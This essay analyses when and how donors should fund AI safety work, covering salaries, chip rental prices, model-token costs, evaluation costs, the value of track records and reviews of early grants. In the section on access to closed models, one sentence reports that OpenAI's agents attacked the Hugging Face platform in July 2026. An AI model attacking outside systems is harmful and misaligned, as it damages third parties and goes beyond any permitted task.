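AI companies also pay partly in shares, which a nonprofit can't offer. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between March and November 2026. An employee who was due $200,000 of shares at the March valuation, and who has to stay a few more years to receive them, would give up nearly $800,000 by leaving now, ignoring any new shares the company has issued since. So 2026 was an expensive year to hire from Anthropic. It may get cheaper after spring 2027, when most employees can sell their shares, since someone with a few million dollars can live on a modest salary.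 Coefficient Giving thinks many people at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. A donor who wants to back such founders may find more of them willing in late 2027 than today.

Raising salaries to attract recruits can cost more than the salaries they are offered. Suppose a nonprofit has ten researchers on $150,000 and wants two more, who won't come for less than $200,000. If it pays everyone the same, its wage bill rises from $1.5 million to $2.4 million, so the two recruits cost $450,000 each. Paying only the recruits the higher rate would cost $200,000 each, but only until the other ten found out and wanted the same pay.

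Whether raising salaries is worthwhile depends on how many good people would join only at the higher salary. In the 2025 discussion, one participant thought doubling the pay of people on existing projects would be a poor use of money. Another replied that it would make safety jobs more competitive with jobs building more capable AI. The first then conceded that it could matter a lot for safety groups, which recruit from a much smaller pool, even if AI companies hardly noticed. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries, so it evidently expects the extra people to be worth the money. If it's right, pay in the field will keep rising for as long as Coefficient Giving keeps expanding.

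### Renting chips

Most AI research runs on Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, and groups that don't own any rent them by the hour. Rental prices rose for most of 2026. The hourly price of a chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's latest generation, rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (April 2026). The older H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, using data from another price tracker, Ornn, reports increases from January to late October of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but this year even the six-year-old A100 went up.

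GPUs have also become more expensive to buy. The list price of the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU that a small research group might own, rose from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000 in August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Part of the reason is a shortage of memory chips, which the research firm TrendForce expects to last through 2027.

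Chip rents then fell in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of supply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays that reporting, quotes an executive who saw some multi-year rents on Nvidia's most advanced chips drop 30–40% within weeks. It also cites Ornn data showing that the hourly B200 price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. SpaceX, which rents out spare capacity, cut its Blackwell rates for smaller customers by 20–35%, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

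The November fall is small next to the earlier rise, since B200 rents that more than doubled by late October and then fell 8.8% would still be about twice their January level. The fall may help safety groups more than most customers, though. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports Elon Musk saying that prices are dropping for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, while large, well-connected clusters are getting more expensive. Musk runs SpaceX, which sells both, so he isn't a neutral source, but the pattern matches SpaceX's price cuts.

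Even at the higher prices, a small team's bill is manageable. Running eight H100s all year takes about 70,000 chip-hours, which cost roughly $140,000 at January's price and $210,000 at August's. Prices also vary widely between sellers. The cloud company Nebius charged $3.85 for an H100 hour until the end of September and $4.50 from October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At the October price, eight H100s would cost about $315,000 a year, so choosing a cheaper seller could save a team more than the increase since January.

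Donors have some influence over safety researchers' salaries but none over chip prices. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The $1.8 billion expected from safety funders this year would cover about 17 days of that spending.

### The price of a good enough model, and of the best one

Many safety researchers use models that belong to someone else and pay per token, a short chunk of text that the model reads or writes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They combined these with records of how many tokens each model had used to calculate the cost of running it on three standard tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real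 software bugs). They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time.

The cost of reaching a fixed score fell about fivefold a year on the science questions and nearly twelvefold on the mathematics, and Gundlach and colleagues put the overall decline at 5 to 10 times a year. The software figure is similar, but it is based on only 13 data points and its confidence interval includes no fall. Prices fell fastest for strong models. The cost fell about 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

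Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because each new record needed a larger model or much longer reasoning. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, setting the record costs ten times as much. On the science questions, roughly half the measured progress disappears once the cost of running the test is held constant. The range of 3 to 18 is rough because it comes from only a handful of record-setting models on each test.

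*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with estimates of each model's ability based on 64 benchmarks. At constant ability, the price of a token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the decline came in 2025, when better models replaced older ones at similar prices. When Zhu excluded six benchmarks that may have leaked into models' training data, the annual fall was about 29%, with an interval that includes zero.

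A 40% fall is a factor of about 1.7, far less than 5 to 10. The two studies differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu averaged over all models on sale, and partly because they covered different months. Price per token is also an imperfect measure, since a newer model may use more tokens on the same task. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but that analysis applied token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 to every earlier month. Epoch AI estimates that the price per completed task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data include too few of the same models to test that.

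How much a grantee gains from falling AI prices depends on how freely it can switch models. A team that uses AI to write code or sort data can move to the cheapest adequate model as new ones appear, and so benefits from something like the fast decline in prices. A team that needs the same model from one year to the next saves almost nothing, because existing models rarely change price. Zhu found that their list prices fell only about 7% a year. A team studying the most capable system available has to pay the frontier price.

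Even teams that want AI mainly as labour may not need frontier models. An analysis from Redwood Research capped a model's spending on each task at between a quarter and one thirty-second of the cost of a human. The length of task that models could complete within the cap still doubled about every three months. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where a model costing $0.10 per run matched the performance of a $1.00 model from three months earlier.

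### What evaluations cost

The price of frontier models affects evaluators most, because they are supposed to test new models at their best. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run the most powerful setting of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues found that running SWE-bench Verified once costs thousands of dollars on some models. They also found that the average cost of a benchmark run across all models has stayed flat or risen, even though the price of reaching any given score has fallen.

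A single run is seldom enough, since a model can do well or badly by luck. Epoch AI repeats a benchmark 8 to 16 times for many of the models it tests. A group that ran a $2,000 benchmark ten times on each of ten models would spend $200,000, not including the cost of analyzing the results. Gundlach and colleagues worry that such costs will shut out academic groups. Private firms such as Artificial Analysis now run benchmarks too, but they keep some of the price information private. Tests of agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves, cost even more, and the study didn't cover them.

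Much safety research, such as Chen and colleagues' short training runs on small open models, needs far less than this. But measuring what the newest systems can do is expensive, and governments and other funders increasingly want it done.

### Access to closed models

Any customer can send prompts to a closed model that a company has released and record the answers, which is enough for many experiments. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But interpretability researchers need to see a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and what happens inside it as it works, and customers usually can't see either in a closed model.

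Customers also depend on the company's terms and spare capacity. The Decoder reported that in early 2026 OpenAI moved business users of its coding tool from a flat charge per message to charges per token, and Anthropic changed its usage limits. In the 90 days to 8 April, Anthropic's service for programmers was up 98.95% of the time, or down for about 23 hours. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that some old models became more expensive to use over time, generally because the cheapest providers had stopped offering them. A researcher who wants to repeat a 2024 experiment on the same model may have to pay more or may not find it at all.

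AI companies give a few outsiders much greater access by invitation. METR worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on ways to test models before release. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, helped conduct an independent investigation. Companies look for reputation and trust when choosing whom to invite, so a donor can't buy this access for a new group. But a donor can pay for the staff and experience that might earn the group an invitation in a few years, which is one reason to fund evaluators before they seem necessary.

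Open models, whose weights anyone can download, give researchers much of the access they can't get to closed ones. Researchers can look inside them, retrain them and keep a copy indefinitely. They are also cheap. In November 2025 open models made up most of the best-value options at low and moderate prices, according to Gundlach and colleagues, while closed models held the highest scores. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A model a year behind may be good enough for research on how deception arises or how to train it away. But researchers can't use it to find out whether the newest model can break out of its test environment, or how a company trains and monitors its own systems.

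### A cost index for one team

Suppose a safety team spends 70% of its budget on pay and 30% on computing, including model use, and that pay rises 20% in a year. The 20% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure well. The cost of doing the same work next year, as a share of this year's cost, is

**0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × c,**

where c is next year's price of computing relative to this year's. If the team can use whichever model is cheapest and its computing costs fall 80%, c is 0.2 and the total is 0.84 + 0.06 = 0.90. The team saves 10%, despite the pay rise. If it must use frontier models and their cost triples, c is 3 and the total is 0.84 + 0.90 = 1.74.

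| What happens to computing costs | Change in total cost |
|---|---|
| 80% fall (Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate at a fixed score) | −10% |
| 40% fall (Zhu's main estimate) | +2% |
| No change | +14% |
| Half the computing falls 80%, half triples | +32% |
| Triples (the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' frontier range) | +74% |

Computing prices have to fall about 47% to offset the rise in salaries. After one year of an 80% fall, computing is only about 7% of the first team's budget, so further falls save it little while salaries keep rising. If both trends continued, the team's costs would be 2% above their starting level after two years and 21% above it after three. The frontier team's costs would be 3.7 times their starting level after two years, and most of its budget would go to computing.

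The index exaggerates the problem for frontier teams because it holds the quantity they buy fixed. In practice, a team whose costs triple will test fewer models, repeat each test fewer times or do its first drafts on a cheaper model. The index also leaves out gains in what each test is worth. A test of a much more capable model is probably more useful than last year's test of a weaker one, and that gain belongs in A, the usefulness of the work.

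### What a price rise does to the marginal dollar

The price p appears twice in the formula for the marginal dollar. Collecting the two gives

**m = A × K^n × F^(−n) × p^(n − 1).**

When n is below 1, the exponent on p is negative, so a higher price lowers the marginal dollar's value. When n is 1, the exponent is zero and the price has no effect. When n is above 1, the exponent is positive, so a higher price raises the marginal dollar's value.

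Suppose n = 1, donors spend $100 million, and a unit of work costs $1 million, so the field does 100 units. If the price doubles, the same money pays for 50. The next unit is then worth twice as much, because many of the better projects haven't been done yet. It also costs twice as much, so an extra dollar does as much good as before.

Applied to the team's costs, and treating them as the price for the whole field, the formula gives:

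| Change in cost | Marginal dollar, n = 0 | n = 0.5 | n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | +11% | +5% | no change |
| +2% | −2% | −1% | no change |
| +74% | −43% | −24% | no change |

With n = 0.5, a donor who expects costs to rise 74% in a year needs a 32% return to justify waiting, if nothing else changes. With the 10% saving, a donor could lose 5% while waiting and still break even.

The cancellation at n = 1 also means that an estimate of crowding need not change when new money bids up salaries. Suppose again that spending triples and capacity doubles, but hiring also raises the price of work by half. Donors then buy only twice as much work, which the field can use well, but each unit costs 1.5 times as much. The marginal dollar is worth two thirds of its old value, the same as when prices stayed constant.

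All this assumes that donors' total spending stays fixed in dollars when prices rise, which may not be true. Foundations often increase a grant so that the grantee can keep its staff. If all donors increase their giving to match higher prices, the field does as much work as before and is just as crowded, but each unit of work costs more. The value of the marginal dollar is then inversely proportional to the price, whatever n is, so a 20% price rise would cut it by about 17%. Coefficient Giving pushes in this direction by encouraging bigger budgets for pay and computing.

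The formula also assumes that capacity is fixed. This is about right if salaries rise because groups are competing for the same few senior researchers, since the money then mostly moves people between employers. But if higher pay brings in people who would otherwise have gone to AI companies, capacity grows. At n = 0.5, a 20% price rise doesn't reduce the value of the marginal dollar if it also adds 20% to capacity. The disagreement about nonprofit salaries is therefore partly about how much higher pay increases capacity.

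Finally, the result holds only if everyone's prices move together, because crowding eases when other donors' money buys less work. When one evaluation group's costs rise 74% while the rest of the field gets cheaper, nothing offsets the rise, and a dollar given to that group pays for 43% less work. A donor committed to that group needs a 74% return to justify waiting a year, unless next year's tests are worth a good deal more than this year's. A donor to research on small open models can largely ignore computing prices and focus on staff instead.

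## What does a donor learn by waiting for track records?

The staff of a new group are hard to judge because they have done little together that a donor can check. A year later the group has a track record of papers, hires, meetings with officials and missed deadlines. People who favour waiting argue that donors who can see these results will choose better grantees, and that the better choices will more than make up for the delay. The improvement in a decision that comes from learning something first is called the value of information.

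### A worked case

Suppose 30% of new projects are good and produce 10 units of benefit per dollar, while the other 70% produce 1. A donor who gives today and can't tell them apart gets an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 units per dollar. Suppose also that after a year anyone can see which projects are good, and that waiting reduces a dollar's value by 30%, which is within the range of the earlier growth examples. A donor who waits can then give only to good projects and gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 units per dollar.

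Waiting nearly doubles what the money achieves, but only if the donor has plenty of projects to choose from. A donor who follows just one project has a 30% chance of finding that it is good, and otherwise must start again a year late with another untested project. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 3.7, or about 3.9, which is hardly better than giving now.

Larger funders can see the same results. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they have mostly filled a good project's budget by the time the donor gives, which lowers the value of another dollar there from 10 to 3. A dollar is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 on average. The delay reduces that to about 3.1, so waiting becomes worse than giving at once.

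| Chance that larger funders fill the gap | Value of waiting | Break-even return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | −47% |
| 20% | 6.0 | −39% |
| 50% | 4.6 | −19% |
| 80% | 3.1 | +20% |
| 100% | 2.1 | +76% |

Waiting is better than giving now only if that chance is below about 67%. Public information helps every donor choose better, so good projects get their money sooner, which is what the donor wanted. But it also means the donor's own dollar makes less difference.

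### What larger funders leave behind

A project is legible when outsiders can easily evaluate it through its results, reputation or clear plans. Legible projects attract money quickly. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, whose charity evaluations are among the most legible work in philanthropy. The gift replaced a commitment of $175 million for the year. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, both organisations then lowered their funding thresholds, so their next dollar now funds work that would have missed the old standard. The gift was for global health, but Coefficient Giving could do the same for any AI safety group whose results convinced it. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by over 50% in 2025 and plans another large increase, so it is more likely than before to fill obvious funding gaps.

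Zvi Mowshowitz has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants three times. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications, but by 2025 there were more good ones than he could support. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he tells donors to give where they have local knowledge and to be more excited about projects that are harder for others to evaluate. He argues that the best of the easily evaluated projects probably already have funding, so other funders have passed over the ones still seeking it.

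Economists call this adverse selection, and it can be costly for a donor who arrives late and can't interpret the track records. Suppose larger funders back 80% of the good projects and 20% of the poor ones. Only about 10% of the remaining projects are good, and a dollar given to one at random is worth about 1.9, half the value of a dollar given blindly a year earlier. Linch, who evaluated grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, warned donors about this in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). Funders often don't publish the bad things they know about a project. Linch's reasons are that the information may be private, that publishing it can look like "punching down", and that one funder's public rejection can lead others to reject the project without evaluating it. Many donors also never ask whether another funder has turned a project down.

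A donor who learns that a project narrowly missed out on funding, however, has little reason to think worse of it. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang 2026) examines a US stimulus law that briefly let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants its ranking would otherwise have excluded. Their papers had about as much citation impact per dollar as those from 458 grants that met the usual standard. A rejection also means little if the funder's reason was political or legal. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that the largest funders will probably not pay for 501(c)(4) political work. If the chance that they fill such a gap is only 20%, waiting for a record is still worth 6.0 in the worked case.

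A foundation and a single donor can also fall into the "funder chicken" that Manifund complains about. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes a real case. GiveWell thought that SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms, could use $6.3 million, but a donor planning to give $1 million wanted SCI to have more. If GiveWell had counted that gift towards its target, SCI would still have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell compromised on a target of $6.8 million, so the donor's gift raised SCI's total by about half a million.

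To stop small donors from playing this game, GiveWell had Good Ventures announce its grants before the giving season began. But it accepted that donors in 2015 would partly offset the gifts made in 2014, because they could see what each charity had already received. So the arrangement protects a gift for one season, and a donor who waits a year for results loses most of that protection.

### The chance of changing one's mind

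In the 2025 online discussion about AI company shares, one commenter thought donors would be noticeably wiser in a year and might regret gifts made in the meantime. The commenter had once put a large share of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, which can give only to 501(c)(3)s, and later decided the best opportunities were not 501(c)(3)s.

The commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a donor's favourite project today is X, and $1 for X now does as much good as $1.70 for X in a year. A donor who was sure to stay with X would need a 70% return to justify waiting. But by next year the donor might have found something better, so $1.40 that they can spend on anything is worth as much to them as $1.70 that must go to X. The return they need falls to 40%. In this example, being free to choose again adds about 21% to the value of a dollar, whereas perfect information in the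 worked case multiplies it by 2.7. The commenter called the effect substantial but did not think it outweighed the reasons for giving early.

Several people replied that donors learn by spending. One said the commenter might have looked harder and noticed the political opportunities sooner if they had been trying to make a donation that year. Another expected donors to be wiser in a year mainly because the field would have done things it could learn from, and thought it would learn more if donors spent more. A third suggested that donors list the questions whose answers would change their strategy, then fund projects that help answer them.

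As with the tests and methods that earlier funders paid for, this argument is convincing for donors as a group but much less so for someone with $20,000, who can learn from everyone else's experiments. But larger funders can learn from those experiments too, and will then compete for the same projects.

### What a year settles

Open Philanthropy's grant staff often write down predictions when they recommend a grant and check them later. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives examples from across the foundation's causes. One staff member put a 60% chance on a grantee hiring analysts within three months and senior staff within nine. Others predicted that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date, that the foundation would want to renew a grant, or that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

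A year is usually long enough for a donor to learn whether a group has hired well, finished what it promised, kept its staff and spent its money sensibly, though it may be too short if the project runs late. When GiveWell checked its grant predictions, it found that some planned analyses were not ready by the date it had forecast, typically because the grantees' work had taken longer than expected.

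A donor learns much less in a year about whether research or advocacy has reduced the risk from AI. The critic who had run an advocacy group compared the problem with malaria, where a funder can check whether cases fell and learn which grants worked. The critic argued that an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and that by the time anyone knows, it will be too late to change the grants. So donors must rely on substitutes such as citations, expert opinion or use by governments, and each of these can go up without making anyone safer. A donor's estimate of AI timelines may also change in a year, but that affects the whole field and does little to help the donor choose between grantees.

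Waiting gains much less in the worked case if the record shows only whether a group delivers. Suppose a project is good only if the group delivers, which has a 60% chance, and its line of work turns out to matter, which has a 50% chance, for the same 30% overall. After a year the donor knows which groups deliver but nothing more about which lines of work matter, so a group with a clean record has a 50% chance of being good. A dollar given to that group is worth 5.5, or 3.85 after accounting for the delay. That is almost no gain over giving at once, even if no other funder reacts. If larger funders fill the gap as often as before, a dollar held back is worth only about 1.7.

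### How well do early judgements predict later results?

A track record is worth waiting for only if a good one raises the chance that a project is good by enough to make up for the delay. If waiting reduces a donation's value by 30% and other funders don't react, a good first year has to raise that chance from 30% to at least 48%.

Early judgements are often less accurate than this. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them. Prieto reports a Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, of 0.217. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Events the staff gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, but the staff were not good at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, and staff usually scored their own, which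 may have biased the result in their favour.

Scientific funders have much larger samples. Wang reviews a study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants over thirty years. When one grant led to a highly cited paper and another didn't, the review panel had ranked the successful one higher only 52% of the time. In Australia, 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost out with different reviewers. These outcome studies cover only funded proposals, however, and panels may be better at rejecting hopeless applications than at ranking good ones.

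Wang avoided this problem by comparing the review scores of 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected with their later citations. Papers with the highest average scores were later cited more than papers drawn by lottery. Papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did were cited no more than the lottery papers, within five percentile points. This is some evidence against Mowshowitz's advice to back what others can't see, although a conference reviewer knows far less about an author than a donor who has worked with them. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, which is closer to judging a track record than a plan.

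Venture capitalists face a similar problem. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) reports that one successful firm's scores for start-ups when it first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) covers more than 8,000 start-ups that one early-stage investor considered, and finds that the investor had some skill at choosing among them. Of the companies it backed, 32% went on to raise more than $10 million, compared with 15% of those it studied closely and turned down. The investor's scores for the team predicted which companies would raise their first $1 million but not which would raise $10 million or survive. Scores for the product and its market did better on both.

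A young safety group's second grant is like a start-up's first $1 million. A donor who treats that grant as proof of quality may mainly be learning that other funders also like the founders. The donor would learn more by asking who has used the group's work, and for what.

Most of this evidence concerns judgements made before funding, so it doesn't directly test the value of a one-year record. If anything, it suggests that such a record is more valuable, because donors know so little at the start. But records can also mislead. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson tested the early records of venture capital firms. Each extra company that went public among a firm's first ten investments predicted a rate up to 8% higher among its later ones, and the effect faded with time. If grantees behaved the same way, even three extra early successes would raise a 30%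 chance of success to only about 37%.

The venture capital firms that succeeded early had mostly invested in the right industries and regions at the right time, and they did not keep choosing industries and regions well. Nanda and colleagues attribute most of these firms' lasting advantage to better access to deals. An AI safety group that succeeds early may likewise do well later because its success attracts applicants and funders.

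### Learning without waiting

A donor can also pay to learn. Kerr and colleagues imagine a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. On average it loses $10, so it isn't worth funding. But suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $1,000 minus $110, or $890 on average. Since a good result happens one time in ten, the test is worth up to $89. Venture capitalists invest this way, putting small sums into many companies and much larger sums into the few that do well.

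Suppose a donor spends 20% of their money now on small trial grants, worth 3.7 per dollar. After six months they know which projects are good, the delay has reduced the value of giving by only 15%, and there is a 40% chance that larger funders have already stepped in. The remaining 80% of the money is then worth about 6.1 per dollar, and the whole budget averages 5.6, much better than giving everything now or waiting a year in competition with larger funders. But the average drops to 3.2 if the donor learns no sooner than everyone else, and to about 3.4 if the trial shows only whether a group delivers. A trial grant is therefore most useful when it tests the idea itself, for example by paying for one decisive experiment, and when the donor stays in close contact with the people doing the work.

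Several funders already make grants of a suitable size. The Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000, and Manifund's regrantors can decide within days, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. A Long-Term Future Fund manager wrote in late 2024 that more than two thirds of the trainees in each MATS cohort usually apply to the fund. A grant lets them do useful research and build a record while they look for jobs.

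In staged funding, the donor promises a larger sum and releases it as the grantee meets agreed conditions. The grantee can then plan for several years, and the donor can still stop. Donors need to choose the conditions carefully. The advocacy critic complained that funders never said how many meetings or press mentions they expected, and that with clear targets the group might have changed its plans or declined the work. A grantmaker replied that targets invite gaming, since a group could arrange hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Mowshowitz thinks that having to justify their existence repeatedly distracts people and distorts their work, and that donors should not make people who have earned their trust prove themselves every year.

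Donors often do better to pay for an evaluation than to wait. If a donor spends 5% of a gift on research and gives the rest straight away, the research only has to raise the chance of picking a good project from 30% to just over 32%. Waiting a year would have to raise it to 48%. Evaluators can also estimate how much a gift would change, which a track record doesn't show. In August 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch ran its AI forecaster on 18 open proposals for AI safety work, as described in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*. For each proposal, it estimated the chance that an outside body would rely on the project's new work by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, and if they met the full request. The forecast for giving nothing allowed for other donors stepping in.

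The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had the highest forecast chance of success without the gift, at 78%, and a full donation raised it only to 81%. ControlAI, an advocacy group, went from 39% to 70%. Evitable, a campaign group, started higher than ControlAI, at 57%, and still gained 26 points. These figures are rough because the forecaster did not contact the applicants, the projects differ in their outcomes and the sums they requested, and the account comes from a FutureSearch employee. Even so, the difference between the forecasts with and without the gift is closer to what a donor needs to know than either forecast alone.

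For a donor with little time, delegating is even easier. The delegate only has to choose better than the donor would, and can act before a record becomes public. But the donor takes on the delegate's blind spots, and Mowshowitz worries about people handing too many decisions to large institutions. Choosing a delegate by past successes brings back the problem that Nanda and colleagues found, because early wins may reflect good timing more than good judgement. When Giving What We Can (2023) evaluated Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, it also read the private reasoning behind a selection of the fund's grants. It then planned to put half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund into Longview's fund. An evaluator can check reasoning without waiting years to see how the grants turn out.

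## Which early donations look best in hindsight?

Some AI safety grants are now old enough for donors to see what became of them. If giving early does more good, their results should be some of the best evidence for it. People who have reviewed these grants have found a few spectacular successes, but most of the reviewers were funders assessing their own grants, and each defined success differently.

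### Two rounds of grants reviewed in full

The most independent review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covers the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. Two years after the second round, Sempere searched Google and two online forums for evidence of each grantee's work, then rated how each grant had turned out compared with expectations. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

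| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% and did not explain why this was lower than the 48% in his own table. The true rate could also be higher, because when he followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. If all six of the unclear grants went well, the rate would be 74%. With so few grants, luck alone could move the 48% by nearly 20 points in either direction.

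These ratings measure results against expectations, not the good done per dollar. A $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI risk, did better than expected because his average views grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere did not know whether those viewers became researchers or donors. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow met expectations because, according to its organiser, the money kept the centre open until 2020.

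An even earlier set of grants came from a 2015 competition for AI safety research, held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, added $1,186,000 to the prize money. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the 37 winning projects after a year and a half. Its staff thought four were especially likely to help the field grow. They considered another nine promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and thought these probably would not have happened without the competition. They thought eight other grants went to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway.

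Unusually, this review tried to estimate what the foundation's own money had changed. About eight projects had fallen below the funding line before that money arrived. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Counting all eight may overstate the money's effect, because the institute might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. Open Philanthropy concluded that its money had probably added little to the competition's wider effect on the field, since the competition would have gone ahead regardless. So a donor can give at the beginning of a field and still be paying for marginal projects, if someone else has already paid for the best ones.

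The reviewers had worked on the competition themselves. Daniel Dewey had helped to run it before he joined the foundation, and Howie Lempel had managed the foundation's part in it. Lempel thought the grant had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

### Manifund's favourites

In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) reviewed grants from Manifund's regranting programme soon after joining its staff. He picked three he liked and three he thought were a poor fit for the programme. He called his opinions "low-confidence, hot takes."

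His three favourites cost $189,200 in total. They were the first funding for the research group Timaeus, support for ChinaTalk (a newsletter on China and technology that two people ran part-time), and $9,000 for a yearly survey of safety research. The three poor fits cost $550,000 in total and went to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, to Epoch AI, and to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. All three already had other funders.

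This seems to support early giving, but the programme exists to find projects that other funders have missed, and Richardson marked grants down partly because the recipients already had money. So a donor can't tell from his choices whether a dollar to Epoch AI did less good than a dollar to ChinaTalk. Manifund's Austin Chen comments in the same piece that some of the "poor fit" grantees deserve much more funding.

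The verdicts also depend on when someone judges the grant. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had used his regranting budget to fund the centre's own publication. He objected that the publication was only a few weeks old. He said a better example would be his earlier grant to WMDP, a benchmark that measures a model's dangerous knowledge, because it was similar and had had more time. In 2026 Manifund listed the WMDP grant among its greatest successes.

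Manifund asked an AI system to rank all its grants in hindsight, then published the system's first five choices and its eighth. One grant of $7,200 paid the philosopher Rob Long for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested Claude Opus 4 for signs of welfare. Another grant gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which has grown from eight people to about forty. Manifund was less excited about that grant because Apollo already had $2 million from larger funders.

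All six successes date from 2023 and 2024. They cover seven projects and about $740,000, out of the 201 projects and $5.1 million counted in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Manifund published the list of successes to raise money for its next round and gave no results for the other 194 projects. The programme could have been a very good use of money even if most of those achieved little, but readers can't tell how good from the successes alone.

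### What the Timaeus return measures

Manifund's strongest example of a successful early donation is Timaeus, which raised $599,700 in 2023, including about $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. By that estimate, the regrantors' share is worth $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme has spent in total.

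The result depends heavily on the 20% share. Four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus, which would justify a larger share. But Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads Resolution, and Coefficient Giving may have been backing mainly him. Only $108 million of the grant is firm.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Return, counting all $160M | Return, counting the firm $108M |
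|---|---|---|
| 50% | 133-fold | 90-fold |
| 20% | 53-fold | 36-fold |
| 5% | 13-fold | 9-fold |

If Timaeus deserves 5% of the full grant, the regrantors' stake is worth about $1.9 million and no longer covers the cost of the programme. Timaeus would have to deserve at least 14% for the stake to cover it.

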